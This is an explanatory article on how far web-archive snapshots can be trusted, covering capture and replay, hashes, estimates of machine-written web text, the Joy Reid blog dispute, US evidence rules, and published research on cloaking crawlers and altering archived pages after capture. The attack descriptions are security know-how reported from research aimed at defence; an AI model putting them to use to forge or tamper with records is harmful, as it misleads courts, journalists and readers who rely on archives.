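# Trusting web archives and retrieved records when machine-written text can be inserted anywhere

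## What a web archive records and how a snapshot can mislead

A web archive copies web pages and lets people view the copies later. The best known is the Wayback Machine, which the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, opened to the public in 2001. It passed one trillion saved pages in October 2025, according to the Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). Edwards (2026), who manages the Archive's infrastructure, put the current intake at 800 million pages a day.

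People need web archives because pages change and vanish. A quarter of some two million links in New York Times articles from 1996 to 2019 no longer work, according to a study cited in Project Liberty's *Digital archives* (2024), and the Wayback Machine has supplied replacements for 20 million dead links on Wikipedia. A US appeals court accepted its copies as evidence in 2018. Patent lawyers use archives to establish when someone first described an invention in public, as Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) note in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, a study of eight archiving services. Language models now draw on saved web text too. In all these uses, a snapshot (one archived copy labelled with its capture time) serves as evidence of what somebody said and when. It is often good evidence, but usually for a narrower claim than the one it is used to support.

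### From request to replay

In an invented example, the water utility of a town called Marlow Bay posts a notice about its fourth well. The notice names the chief engineer, Dana Ruiz, is dated 3 March 2024, and reports that a laboratory found 4 micrograms of lead per litre. On 10 June 2025 a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves what servers send, requests the notice's address.

The utility's server answers with technical headers and the text of the page. The crawler then requests the images, style sheets and scripts that the page needs, and writes everything into a WARC file, the standard container for web captures. A WARC file holds both the requests and the full content of the responses, according to *The stack*, a guide from Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for institutions. One of the format's eight record types, listed as "revisit" in the Library of Congress' *Sustainability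 of Digital Formats*, covers duplicates. If the crawler finds the same content that it saved in April, it can record the match instead of storing the bytes again. The June snapshot then shows April's bytes, which is harmless as long as the match was real.

The archive then creates an index entry with the address, the time of capture and the record's location in the WARC file. The Wayback Machine writes the time as fourteen digits in the snapshot's address, so 20250610142205 means 10 June 2025 at 14:22:05.

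An ordinary browser cannot open a WARC file, and Johnston (2026), in *Searching and Exploring the Archived Web with SolrWayback*, warns historians that the format serves preservation rather than research. A reader who picks the June date sees a replay, in which software rebuilds the page from the stored records and rewrites its links to point into the archive. Some services, including the Wayback Machine, keep scripts running, so an archived map still scrolls. Archive.today, whose operator is anonymous, keeps only the page's final appearance.

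A replayed page can combine material captured on different dates, which readers can easily miss. The Wayback Machine fills in each image or script with the capture closest in time to the page's own. If the crawler missed a chart of lead readings in June and captured a newer version in September, the June snapshot may display September's chart. The date at the top applies only to the page's text.

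### Four claims in one snapshot

Someone who cites the June snapshot usually runs four claims together:

- Delivery: the server at that address sent this content to the crawler at the time on the label.
- Fixity: the stored copy has not changed since.
- Attribution: the author and the date printed on the page are true.
- Truth: what the page says is so.

Each claim can be false while the other three are true. Suppose the crawler's clock ran a month slow, and the server sent the notice on 10 July. The claim about delivery is then false, but the file has not been changed, Ruiz did write the notice in March 2024, and the well did hold 4 micrograms.

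Suppose instead that the clock is right, but an archive employee later deletes the sentence in which Ruiz admitted that the utility had known since January. Everything left is true and written by Ruiz, but fixity is lost. Alternatively, the file might be unaltered but written by a press officer in June 2025, who put Ruiz's name and an old date on it to make the utility look prompt. The lead reading is still correct, and only attribution fails. Finally, Ruiz might have written every word on the date shown, but the lead reading could be wrong because the laboratory misplaced a decimal point.

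A web archive can show at most what a server sent, when it sent it, and that the stored copy has not changed since. Archives' marketing does not always make this clear, and their admirers go further. Project Liberty calls an archived, time-stamped page "unimpeachable evidence", but the example that opens its article shows both the strength and the limit of such evidence. In the summer of 2023, the New York Times published a list of ways to cancel student loan debt that ended with death. The paper later replaced that item without a notice and left the original date on the page. Wayback copies preserved the earlier wording and established what the newspaper's server had sent and when. They exposed a failure of attribution at a reputable publisher, because the printed date no longer matched the text beneath it. The archive could do this only because its dates come from its own crawler and not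 from the page.

Even an independent capture shows only that a text existed by a certain date, not when it first appeared. The June 2025 snapshot shows that the Marlow Bay notice existed by then, but not whether it existed in March 2024. The server's HTTP headers hardly help, because they give the time the server responded and sometimes the time the file last changed, but have no standard field for when the file was created.

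### Hashes and signatures

Archivists say a file has "fixity" if it hasn't changed since capture. They test this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from the file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a lead reading in the file from 4 to 14 would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The archive computes the hash at capture, keeps it, and computes it again whenever someone asks. If the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed.

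The WARC format has fields for hashes, and *WARC 1.0*, a specification from the IIPC, a consortium of archiving libraries, lists record integrity among its aims. But the contents list of ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* marks only four fields as mandatory (the record's identifier, length, date and type), so an archive may leave the hashes out. Even if it includes them, anyone who can edit the file can also edit the hashes in it, so a hash protects against tampering only if a copy is stored where the tamperer can't reach it.

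A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret private key. Software combines that key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the private key signed exactly this file. If the archive had signed the June capture, an outsider could not alter it unnoticed, but the archive could still change the file and sign it again. A cryptographic timestamp proves that a file with a given hash existed no later than a given time, which makes it harder for the archive to pass off a newly altered file as an old one.

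If the utility had signed its notice, readers would have some evidence of who issued it, but publishers rarely sign what they post. The padlock in a browser shows that the connection reached the right server, but it gives the visitor nothing that would convince a third person later. The other main check is to compare independent copies, made by separate crawlers under separate control. If a second archive captured the same wording in the same week, a faulty clock or a dishonest employee at the first archive is unlikely to explain the record. A copy of the first archive's copy would add no evidence. None of these checks shows whether the lead reading was accurate.

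### How language models take in web text

A training corpus is the text and images a model learns from. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes its captures as WARC files. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, count an average of 2.74 billion captures per crawl and note that filtered text from this archive goes into the most widely used language models. Developers extract the text, discard menus and other clutter, filter for quality and remove duplicates. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. By that stage the Marlow Bay notice is usually plain text, mostly without its capture time and server headers, and "3 March 2024" is just another phrase in it.

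When a user asks a question in a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents that seem relevant, software places passages from them in the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them, often with links. Changing what a model learns in training requires getting text into the corpus before the developer trains it, whereas one page that ranks well for a question may be enough to change a RAG answer. A reader who follows the link can at best confirm that the page contained the statement, not who wrote the page or whether the statement is right. The owner may also have changed the page by the time the reader arrives.

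### How much of the web machines now write

Language models also write a growing share of the text that archives save. Recent estimates vary from 10 to 50 percent, largely because researchers count different things.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses 33 monthly samples from the Wayback Machine's index, from August 2022 to May 2025. The researchers took the oldest snapshot of each address and ran its longest English paragraph through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35 percent of newly published websites as machine-written or machine-assisted, up from roughly none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. "Newly published" here means newly archived, so an old page that the crawlers found late counts as new.

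Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure by a different method in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They sampled 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl and found signs of machine authorship in 10 percent. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date field, according to the Pew Research Center's account of the method, and those pages are not a random subset.

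The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* finds that 49.9 percent of new English articles in the first quarter of 2026 were mainly machine-written, a share that had been flat for five quarters. Graphite used 55,400 articles and averaged three detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT. It counted only articles and list pieces, leaving out the forums and category pages in Pew's sample. It also did not test how the detectors handle machine drafts that people then rewrote. This matters because many articles now have mixed authorship, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes. A fair reading of these estimates is that a third to a half of new English pages are machine-written, with articles at the upper end.

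Visokay and colleagues give the best estimate for the whole stock of pages, old and new. They scored 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and estimated that about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained machine-written or machine-edited text, with a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. To correct for detector errors, they treated flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms, since almost no machine text existed then. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

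That interval is probably too narrow. The main detector flagged 28.5 percent of bilingual pages from before 2022, and it caught only 36 percent of the machine-written text in a non-English test set. The second detector, which scored English and bilingual pages, did little better than chance once the researchers calibrated it on real web pages. If detectors have become better or worse at spotting newer models, the researchers cannot separate that change from a change in the web itself using this data, so the answer depends on their prior assumptions. For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues report 32.8 percent, while Pew reports 10 percent from the same archive with a version of the same detector. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of text and corrected for missed cases, and Pew did neither. Adjusting roughly for both differences raises Pew's figure to about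 24 percent, still well below 32.8. As Search Engine Journal points out, the Pew, Graphite and Dolezal estimates all rely on Pangram in some form, so their agreement on a rising trend is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Machine-written text is not necessarily false, and Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between its growth and the rate of factual errors. The important change for archives is that anyone can now easily produce plausible notices, minutes or news reports in large quantities, and an archive will save them like any other page. Machine-written text appears on 5.8 percent of pages on .gov domains and 29.5 percent of those on .com. It is most common on sites that few others link to, and pages on those sites probably have fewer independent copies.

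Meanwhile, publishers with editors and corrections policies are making their pages harder to archive. Techdirt's *wayback machine* page reported in June 2026 that Nieman Lab, a journalism research publication, had counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limit the Internet Archive's access. Major publishers that did so earlier feared that AI companies would scrape the archive for training data.

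### Who can interfere

The site owner can most easily make a snapshot misleading. Kirchner and colleagues showed that archives' crawlers are recognisable, so an owner can send a crawler one page and everyone else another. The snapshot then accurately records what the server sent, although no ordinary visitor ever saw it. Owners can also build pages that keep changing during replay.

An outsider can change what a snapshot shows only by exploiting a weakness. Kirchner and colleagues cite 2017 research that found old snapshots still loading material from expired domains, so whoever registered such a domain could control what the snapshot showed.

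A web archive's operator controls the files, the labels and the replay software, and users of Archive.today and Ghost Archive do not know who their operators are. An intruder may gain some of the same control. In October 2024, attackers stole 31 million login records from the Internet Archive, which most other people rely on for their checks, and defaced its front page. Kirchner and colleagues describe damage to accounts and to that page, but not to stored captures.

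The last route requires no access to anyone's systems. Someone sets up a look-alike address for the Marlow Bay utility, publishes a false notice there under Ruiz's name, and submits it to Save Page Now, the Wayback Machine's tool for capturing a page on request. The archive stores the page accurately. The page's hash matches, a signature from the archive would be valid, and a second archive that captured the page would hold the same words. A reader could find the forgery only by noticing the wrong address or telephoning the laboratory.

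## Joy Reid's disputed blog posts and the value of a second archive

In the mid-2000s Joy Reid, later a host on the American news channel MSNBC, kept a blog while working in Florida radio. In late November 2017 the Twitter user Jamie_Maz posted screenshots of old entries that contained derogatory remarks about gay people, and Reid apologised. The same user posted more of them in April 2018. This time, according to Columbia Journalism Review, Reid told the news site Mediaite that she had been hacked.

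Her lawyers had been making that case privately since December. They wrote to Google, which had hosted the blog on Blogger, and to the Internet Archive, asking both to take the old pages down. According to the Internet Archive's statement of April 2018, the lawyers alleged that someone had inserted fraudulent posts, but did not know whether this had happened on the blog or in the archived copies. A forgery in the archive would break fixity, whereas if the posts were forged on the blog, only their attribution to Reid would be false.

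The Archive's staff found no sign of tampering with the snapshots and noted that different entities had archived some of the disputed posts on different dates. They declined to remove the blog, partly because Reid was a journalist, and offered to consider further evidence.

### How a text file hid the snapshots

A robots.txt file is a text file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Crawlers obey it voluntarily. The Wayback Machine also used the file to decide which stored copies to show (inkdroid, 2017), so a new instruction could hide a twelve-year-old page.

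Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University who studies web archives, traced what happened next in *Why we need multiple web archives* (2018), a post on the blog of his research group, WS-DL. On 16 February 2018, the Reid blog's robots.txt file kept crawlers out of only its administration pages. By 21 February the file blocked all crawlers, and by 24 April it specifically blocked the Internet Archive's. Nelson attributes the change to someone associated with Reid. In response to the file, the Archive's software automatically hid the blog's snapshots from the public, without the knowledge of the staff who had refused the lawyers' request. The snapshots still existed, as Rhizome's *Web Archives’ Photoshop Moment* noted in a correction to its own account.

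The Archive already knew that this policy caused trouble. Internet Archive's *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017) described sites that went out of business and let their addresses lapse. A blocking file then appeared at the address and hid the old site's whole history. People complained almost daily. The Archive had stopped consulting robots.txt on US government and military sites and planned to go further. Inkdroid objected that the file was an imperfect but necessary part of a conversation between publishers and archives. That is a reasonable defence of letting people keep a personal site out of an archive, but a much weaker one of letting them withdraw evidence after a dispute has begun, with no human reviewing the request.

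The exclusion was also imperfect. On the afternoon of 24 April the file disappeared from the blog's main address but stayed at a variant beginning with "www", which the Wayback Machine treated as the same site. Readers then discovered that they could get round the block by changing "http" to "https" in a snapshot's address, and they could briefly inspect the pages until the Archive fixed the flaw.

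### Copies at the Library of Congress

The tweets showed about 50 screenshots without links, and Nelson could at first work out dates for only about a dozen. Somebody had edited at least one screenshot to put an image from the top of the blog beside text from halfway down, which gave readers a fair reason to be suspicious of a post that did exist.

Nelson then used a service that searches about 26 public archives at once. It found copies of the blog in five archives besides the Wayback Machine, including the Library of Congress, which does not apply robots.txt exclusions. Five of the Library's snapshots, captured between January 2006 and October 2008, contained the text in the screenshots or something close to it. More importantly, another Library snapshot, from 11 January 2006, contained three of the disputed posts. Reid's lawyers' letters had become public without their attachments, so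 Nelson identified the disputed posts from phrases in the letters.

The Library stored and controlled its own copies, but they were not independent of the Internet Archive's, because the Internet Archive had probably done the crawling, on contract, for a collection about elections. The January snapshot has the same capture time in both archives, to the second, so both copies came from a single crawl.

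Matching copies in the two archives are good evidence that nobody altered the file after the Library of Congress received it. An intruder who rewrote the Wayback Machine's file would also have had to break into the Library and make the same change there. But if the crawler had recorded the page wrongly, or if somebody had altered the file before the Library received it, both archives would hold the same error. Only a second crawler under separate control could have exposed that, and Nelson notes that in 2006 the Internet Archive was almost the only organisation doing such work. DSHR's Blog endorses his argument for many independent archives but points out that the economics of running them are difficult.

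A second archive also could not have exposed a forgery on the blog itself, because every crawler would have saved the forged text. Reid's security consultant, Jonathan Nichols, eventually settled on this explanation, saying that new data had shown no archive was hacked. But a forger who broke into the blog in 2007, for example, could not have changed a snapshot from January 2006, because any forgery had to be on the blog before the crawler arrived.

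### The hours before the capture

The January snapshot is labeled 22:17:38 UTC on 11 January 2006, which was 5:17 p.m. in Florida, where Reid was. Nelson compared this label with the times printed on the blog posts, assuming that the blog used Florida time. He allows that the blog's clock may have been set to UTC, so the table also gives the intervals between post and snapshot for that case.

| Post | Printed time | Gap before capture, Florida time | Gap before capture, UTC |
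|---|---|---|---|
| First disputed post | 10 January, 11:28 | 29 h 49 min | 34 h 49 min |
| Second disputed post | 11 January, 9:23 | 7 h 54 min | 12 h 54 min |
| Last post of the day | 11 January, 16:51 | 26 min 38 s | 5 h 26 min |

The timestamp cannot be in Pacific time, which Nelson also considers because Google's machines were probably in California. A post made at 16:51 in California would have gone up at 00:51 UTC on 12 January, more than two hours after the crawler saved the page.

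The times printed on the posts prove little on their own, because Blogger lets an author change a post's date. An intruder could have written all the disputed posts at 5 p.m. and dated them to that morning or the day before. In *The Internet Archive Can’t Preserve the Web’s History by Itself*, Nelson therefore reduces the forgery theory to two possibilities.

One possibility is that the intruder planted the posts early enough for Reid to see them, but she missed them or left them up. The page shows 11 posts on 9 January, 12 on 10 January and 6 on 11 January, so she was visiting the blog many times a day, and readers could also have alerted her. The other possibility is that the intruder acted between her last post at 4:51 and the crawler's visit at 5:17, backdating the posts and adding links to one of them in her genuine entries. But the intruder could not have known that a crawler was coming,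 because crawls in 2006 were infrequent and irregular, and Save Page Now did not exist until 2013. Under either explanation, the same thing would also have to have happened with every disputed post over several years.

This argument is strong, but it relies on how people behave and is not a technical proof. The 27 minutes are a limit only if Reid would have noticed a strange post when she next published, and on a UTC clock the gap would be over five hours. The snapshot also doesn't show who typed the posts, and someone with her password could have done it. The crawler's clock is a smaller worry. Both archives inherited the same label, so neither confirms the other, but the newest entry on this very busy blog is from that same afternoon. If the clock had been weeks slow, the page would almost certainly have shown later posts.

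### Why the posts had no comments

One serious-sounding piece of evidence from Reid's lawyers was that the disputed posts had no public comments. The lawyers argued that readers would have reacted angrily to such remarks at the time.

The replayed page shows zero comments because of how the Wayback Machine put it together. A script on the blog fetched comment counts from a separate index file. The crawler saved the page on 11 January 2006 and the index on 7 February. On replay, the script could not find the January posts in the February index and treated the missing entries as zero. A post with two hundred comments would also have shown zero. The comments themselves are probably lost, because the Archive's crawler could not follow links that scripts created.

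The lawyers were right that the page looked odd, but that is not evidence for or against forgery. The Wayback Machine already had a tool for checking this. In 2017 its director, Graham, announced a feature that lists each image, script, style sheet and frame on a snapshot, with the difference between its capture time and the page's. He gave legal evidence as a reason for it. Readers open the list through the "About this capture" link on the toolbar, so someone who only looks at the page sees no warning.

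On her programme on Saturday 28 April, Reid still denied writing the posts but said her experts could not conclusively establish a breach, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Joy Reid says she didn’t write ‘hateful things’ — but cannot prove hacking* (2018). In the fuller text that 10News published, she called the posts completely alien to her and said she understood why some people did not believe her, given other things she had written. She also apologised at length for past remarks. That June she apologised again, over posts promoting conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. Salon (2018) observed that neither her statement nor the network's dealt with the posts she had blamed on hackers. Nobody has shown that a forger existed, and the archived pages are strong evidence against it.

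### Archived pages in court

No judge had to decide Reid's dispute, but judges do decide similar ones. Eltgroth (2009), in *Best Evidence and the Wayback Machine*, explains that a party may have to prove two things about an archived page. The printout must match the copy on the Internet Archive's server and, if it matters to the case, that copy must match what the site's owner put online. Courts find the first far easier to settle.

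US federal courts set a low threshold for authenticating evidence. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. An Archive employee usually supplies this in an affidavit or testimony. In *Marten Transport LTD v Plattform Advertising Inc* (2016), a judge in the US District Court for the District of Kansas found one employee's testimony sufficient to authenticate screenshots. The appeals court that accepted Wayback copies in 2018 did so in a computer intrusion case, after the Archive's office manager had explained how it captures pages. In 2009 the same court had upheld a judge's decision to exclude screenshots that nobody had properly authenticated.

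An affidavit from the Internet Archive cost $250 plus $20 or $30 per URL, according to LexisNexis (2019). The Archive prefers not to write them. In a 2013 copy of its guidance for lawyers, it suggests asking the other side to agree that the pages are authentic, or asking the judge to take judicial notice, which means accepting a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably question its source. It also says that the best witness to a page is the party who posted it, which is little help when the author denies having written the page.

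Courts disagree about judicial notice. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a dispute over an online auction, the Fifth Circuit found that a witness who had located the sale terms on another company's website knew too little about that company's records to authenticate them. It also held that the trial judge could not take judicial notice of the terms from a web archive. National Law Journal's *5th Circuit Raises Bar for Website Snapshots* (2022) calls the question novel. The State Bar of Michigan is less concerned about the Archive's neutrality and recommends formally requesting that the opponent admit the record is correct.

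Since December 2017, a party has also been able to use a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which an expert typically checks by comparing hashes. Hashing a replayed page is harder than hashing a file. For the Reid snapshot, a certificate could have shown that a copy in court matched the Archive's file, but not who wrote the posts. The opponent can still dispute who wrote them, as Judicature explains, and a court may demand more evidence from a party with the skill and motive to alter the data.

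French courts were initially more suspicious of Wayback captures. According to the law firm Dreyfus, they excluded the captures for several years because nothing guaranteed that the copies were complete or matched the original site. The captures have no legal presumption of reliability in France. A judicial officer's certified record of a page carries more weight, but the officer has to see the page while it is still online, which is no longer possible for a blog from 2006.

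### Rule proposals on machine-made evidence

American rule-makers have spent three years on evidence from AI systems, and two of their drafts could have applied to archived pages. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes both. The federal judges' committee published draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied the reliability tests for expert witnesses to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters found that phrase too broad, and the committee's revised text covers only "artificial intelligence", defined as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A crawler that saves what a server sends would fall outside that definition. In May 2026 the committee chose to consult specialists before taking the rule further.

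Draft Rule 901(c) is closer to Reid's situation. A party claiming that generative AI had fabricated an item would first need evidence from which a reasonable person could find fabrication. If the party had that evidence, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely authentic than not, which is a higher standard than the usual one. Reid's lawyers would probably have failed at the first step, because they could not say where the alleged insertion took place. The rule also would not have applied to text that a person typed into Blogger, because it covers only fabrication by generative AI.

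The committee is holding this draft in reserve because courts have seen so few cases. Fifteen of 931 judges surveyed had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That figure excludes forgeries that nobody questioned. Furman's report also discusses the "liar's dividend", the risk that jurors who know how easy forgery has become will trust nothing. The committee thinks existing rules can handle this, and cites a case in which a judge properly excluded a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not linked it to the messages at issue.

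Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the current rules mostly suffice against forgeries, including those made with AI. By November 2026 the committee was moving towards shelving its project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. For now, a party who suspects that a machine wrote an archived page has to challenge it under the same rules that would have applied to Reid's blog.

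## Attacks that change what an archived page shows

Joy Reid's lawyers suggested to the Internet Archive that someone might have altered the stored copies of her blog. A few weeks earlier, the University of Washington computer scientists Lerner, Kohno and Roesner had published *Rewriting History*, which describes a way to change what readers of the Wayback Machine see by attacking the replay step, without altering a stored copy.

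Replay software can only redirect links to the archive if it recognises them. Many pages contain scripts that assemble addresses while the page loads, and the software often misses these. The reader's browser then fetches the file from the live web and loads it into the archived page. Researchers call this an archive-escape, and it lets whoever owns the live address choose what the file contains.

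Researchers tested this kind of attack on the Wayback Machine's copy of the Reuters front page from 1 September 2011. The snapshot still requested a script from projecthaile.com, a domain that nobody owned in March 2017. They bought the domain and published their own script on it. The script replaced an opinion piece and its photograph of Barack Obama with the cover image of a 2017 computer security conference and a headline naming the host city. The researchers switched the script off after taking screenshots, and bought the other unowned domains that would have allowed the same attack.

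Lerner's doctoral dissertation, which gives a fuller account, describes two more weaknesses. One arises because the Wayback Machine fills gaps in a snapshot with the capture closest in time. If the crawler never saved a particular script, the first copy anyone saves will fill the gap, even if that happens years later. The owner of the script's domain can therefore change an old snapshot by publishing a hostile version and capturing it with Save Page Now. The change is permanent because every later capture is further from the snapshot's date. Lerner tested this only on pages made for the purpose, because nobody could have undone the damage to a real page.

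The other weakness involves frames, the boxes in which pages show advertisements and other outside material. Browsers stop code in a frame from changing the rest of the page if the two come from different domains. The archive serves both from its own domain, so browsers don't block these changes on replay. To exploit this, an advertiser would have to plant the code before the capture.

### The 2017 survey and the first repairs

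Lerner's team loaded snapshots of 2,692 sites that had ranked among the 500 most popular at some point since 1996, and of 7,000 sites sampled from the top million. Among the popular sites, 73 percent had snapshots that someone could alter, or could have altered by planting code before the capture. In the larger sample, 80 percent did. Counting only attacks that could begin after the capture and gave control of the whole page, the figures were 38 and 65 percent. Archive-escapes affected 22 percent of snapshots from 2007 and nearly 80 percent of the most recent ones, probably because scripts now build so much of a typical page.

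These percentages overstate the danger for most pages, because only the owner of one particular domain can carry out each attack. Just over half of the 2,077 potential attackers on the popular sites could reach the snapshots of only one site. Companies such as Google, whose analytics service could have altered snapshots of 108 sites, had the widest reach but little reason to use it. Domains with no owner were a more realistic danger, since anyone could buy one. The team found 23 that snapshots were escaping to and 60 that should have supplied a file the archive never saved.

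Lerner also checked 840 archived pages cited in 991 US court and agency documents. Archive-escapes affected 57 of them, and in 37 cases would have let an attacker control the whole page. All the domains involved had owners, and Lerner knew of no case in which anyone had used these attacks. That is weak evidence that no one has, because an attacker can switch a script on for the day of a hearing and off afterwards.

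The Internet Archive began repairs before the paper appeared. According to the University of Washington's announcement, *Rewriting History* (2017), it started sending a Content-Security-Policy header, which tells browsers to load files only from the archive. The Archive also launched the list of capture times that later helped to explain Reid's missing comments. The header did not block malicious files saved inside the archive or protect readers whose browsers ignored it, and the list helps only readers who open it.

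*Client-side Reconstruction of Composite Mementos Using ServiceWorker* (Alam, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) presents a small program that runs in the reader's browser and intercepts the requests a replayed page makes, so that live content cannot leak in. Several archives now intercept requests in a similar way.

David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, thought the Washington paper's title was misleading. In *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (DSHR's Blog, 2017), he argued that attacks on an archive's files are worse than attacks on replay, because an archive can repair faulty replay but cannot recover lost or damaged files. He is right about the long run, but a judge or journalist who views an altered snapshot before the archive repairs the replay is still misled.

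### A page owner as the attacker

Eight years later, Kirchner and colleagues tested how well such defences work when the attacker is the page's own publisher. Publishers can prepare a page before any crawler arrives, so they have a much easier task than someone who buys a stray domain. They also have motives, since news sites quietly change articles, governments take down pages that have become awkward, and fraudsters want no evidence of what they served.

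Kirchner and colleagues overstate the novelty of this kind of control over one's own archived pages when they call it previously unheard of. Lerner had already noted that an owner could plant an escape deliberately. Jack Cushman and Ilya Kreymer had told a 2017 web archiving conference that a page could detect when it was being captured or replayed and show something different, as DSHR's Blog recorded at the time. What is new is the working attacks on eight services, including several that had installed defences.

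The researchers set up ten test sites on separate domains and asked each archive to save pages from them. For each request, their software created an address with a random string and gave it to only one archive, so the first visitor had to be that archive's crawler. They also kept the addresses out of the public logs of security certificates, which bots watch for new sites to visit. They saved at least 195 pages with each archive. They chose that number because Perma.cc, a service run by Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, charges for links, and they had bought 200 and used five in testing. They spread the requests over 16 days, at about one an hour. Megalodon, a Japanese archive, blocks bots, so they submitted its pages by hand over 37 days.

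The researchers' server recorded each visitor's internet address, its network and the browser it claimed to be. It also recorded the visitor's TLS fingerprint, a pattern in the settings a program offers when it opens an encrypted connection. The researchers tested only captures that users requested, and the Internet Archive's routine crawls may come from other machines.

### Deceiving the crawler

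Most of the archives were easy to recognise. FreezePage, Ghost Archive and Conifer each crawled from a single IP address, and the Portuguese archive Arquivo.pt, Megalodon and Perma.cc each used two to four. The Wayback Machine used 19, all on the Internet Archive's own network. Its connection settings varied so much that one fingerprinting method produced 1,061 different fingerprints, but a newer method produced only one. Archive.Today was much harder to recognise because it used 47 addresses on 27 networks, and follow-up tests kept finding more.

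A site owner who can recognise an archive's crawler can send it a different page, which is called cloaking. Suppose the Marlow Bay water utility has measured 14 micrograms of lead per litre and has to tell residents. Its server could show 14 to ordinary visitors and 4 to anything that looks like an archive's crawler. The stored page would contain no sign of the switch, because the utility's server chose which version to send. The page would still match its hash, and a second archive would also store 4 if the utility recognised that archive's crawler.

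A site owner who only wants to stay out of these archives has few honest ways to do it. Kirchner and colleagues found that the eight archives either did not request robots.txt or ignored its rules, so the file that hid Reid's blog in 2018 would not have stopped their crawlers. They regard the wish to opt out as legitimate and suggest that archives develop a transparent way to do so.

Owners can also hide the switch in the page itself, without knowing anything about crawlers. A site can use its Content-Security-Policy header to forbid browsers from running certain scripts. The utility could write a script that changes 14 to 4 and forbid it in the header, so that browsers don't run it on the live site. An archive that serves the page from its own domain drops the header, because the original rules could block the archive's copies of the page's files. The script then runs, and the archived notice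 shows 4.

This attack worked on all eight archives, including Archive.Today. Archive.Today removes scripts from its snapshots, but only after running them during capture, so the attack presumably changes the page there before the snapshot is saved.

FreezePage also had the opposite weakness because it disables scripts. If a page first shows a 4 and uses a script to correct it to 14, the archived copy still shows 4. FreezePage advertises that customers can "prove exactly what was at a web address" on a given date.

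### Changing the snapshot afterwards

In all these attacks, the owner must choose the false content before the capture. Kirchner and colleagues also built what they call anachronistic attacks, in which the owner chooses it afterward.

In one version, the archived page refers to a file inside the archive with a date far in the future, such as 2050. The archive has no capture from 2050, so it supplies the nearest one, which is always the newest. The page looks normal until someone saves the file. To change its notice, the utility publishes the file and asks the archive to save it. The old snapshot then loads the file and shows a 4. The utility can change the notice again by saving a newer version. Lerner's injected file worked only once because the old page requested a capture near its own date, so the archive always supplied the earliest copy. Blocking content from outside the archive does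 not prevent this attack, because the file comes from the archive.

This attack works only if scripts run during replay, the owner can predict the snapshot's address, and the archive returns the file in its original form. It failed on FreezePage and Perma.cc because the researchers found no way to predict the addresses these services give to snapshots.

In the other version, the snapshot fetches new content from the owner's server, as the Reuters page did by accident. The Wayback Machine's 2017 header was meant to prevent this, but it did not cover every page on the Archive's domain. Browsers let pages from the same domain work together, so code in a snapshot could open an unprotected page, such as an error message, and make the request from there. Most of the archives that keep scripts running had some variant of this weakness.

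| Archive | Crawler addresses seen | Forbidden script runs in the archive | Owner can change snapshot with a file archived later | Owner can change snapshot from the live web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | 19 | yes | yes | yes |
| Archive.Today | 47 and rising | yes | no | no |
| Perma.cc | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Megalodon | 3 | yes | in one view only | in one view only |
| Ghost Archive | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
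| Arquivo.pt | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| FreezePage | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Conifer | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

*Memories at risk* (2025), a press release from Kirchner's university, TU Braunschweig, reports that the team could modify its archived pages at seven of the eight archives "at any time". That is a fair summary with two qualifications. Megalodon tightened its security in January and February 2025, during the study, and by the end the attack worked there only in an alternative view without the site's toolbar. The attacks also worked at all seven only because the researchers had prepared their pages in advance. A snapshot of a page whose owner planted nothing is not open to these attacks, although it may still have the accidental leaks that Lerner found.

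An owner could combine the two approaches by blocking the crawlers of archives that resist alteration, leaving readers with the ones that can be altered. This would work least well against Archive.Today, the only service whose snapshots outsiders could not change, because its crawlers are also the hardest to recognise. Archive.Today is not necessarily the safest archive overall, though, because its own operator has altered snapshots.

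The attacks that later alter a snapshot leave traces in the page's code. Ordinary readers never see these traces, and Kirchner and colleagues think even experts would struggle to find them. An owner who is caught may also have a plausible excuse, since replays can change without an attack. *The Disintegration Loops* (2026), from Nelson's research group WS-DL, shows a page that Perma.cc captured in 2019 and that looked different when replayed in 2026. A difference between two viewings of a snapshot is therefore a reason to inspect the code, but not proof of tampering.

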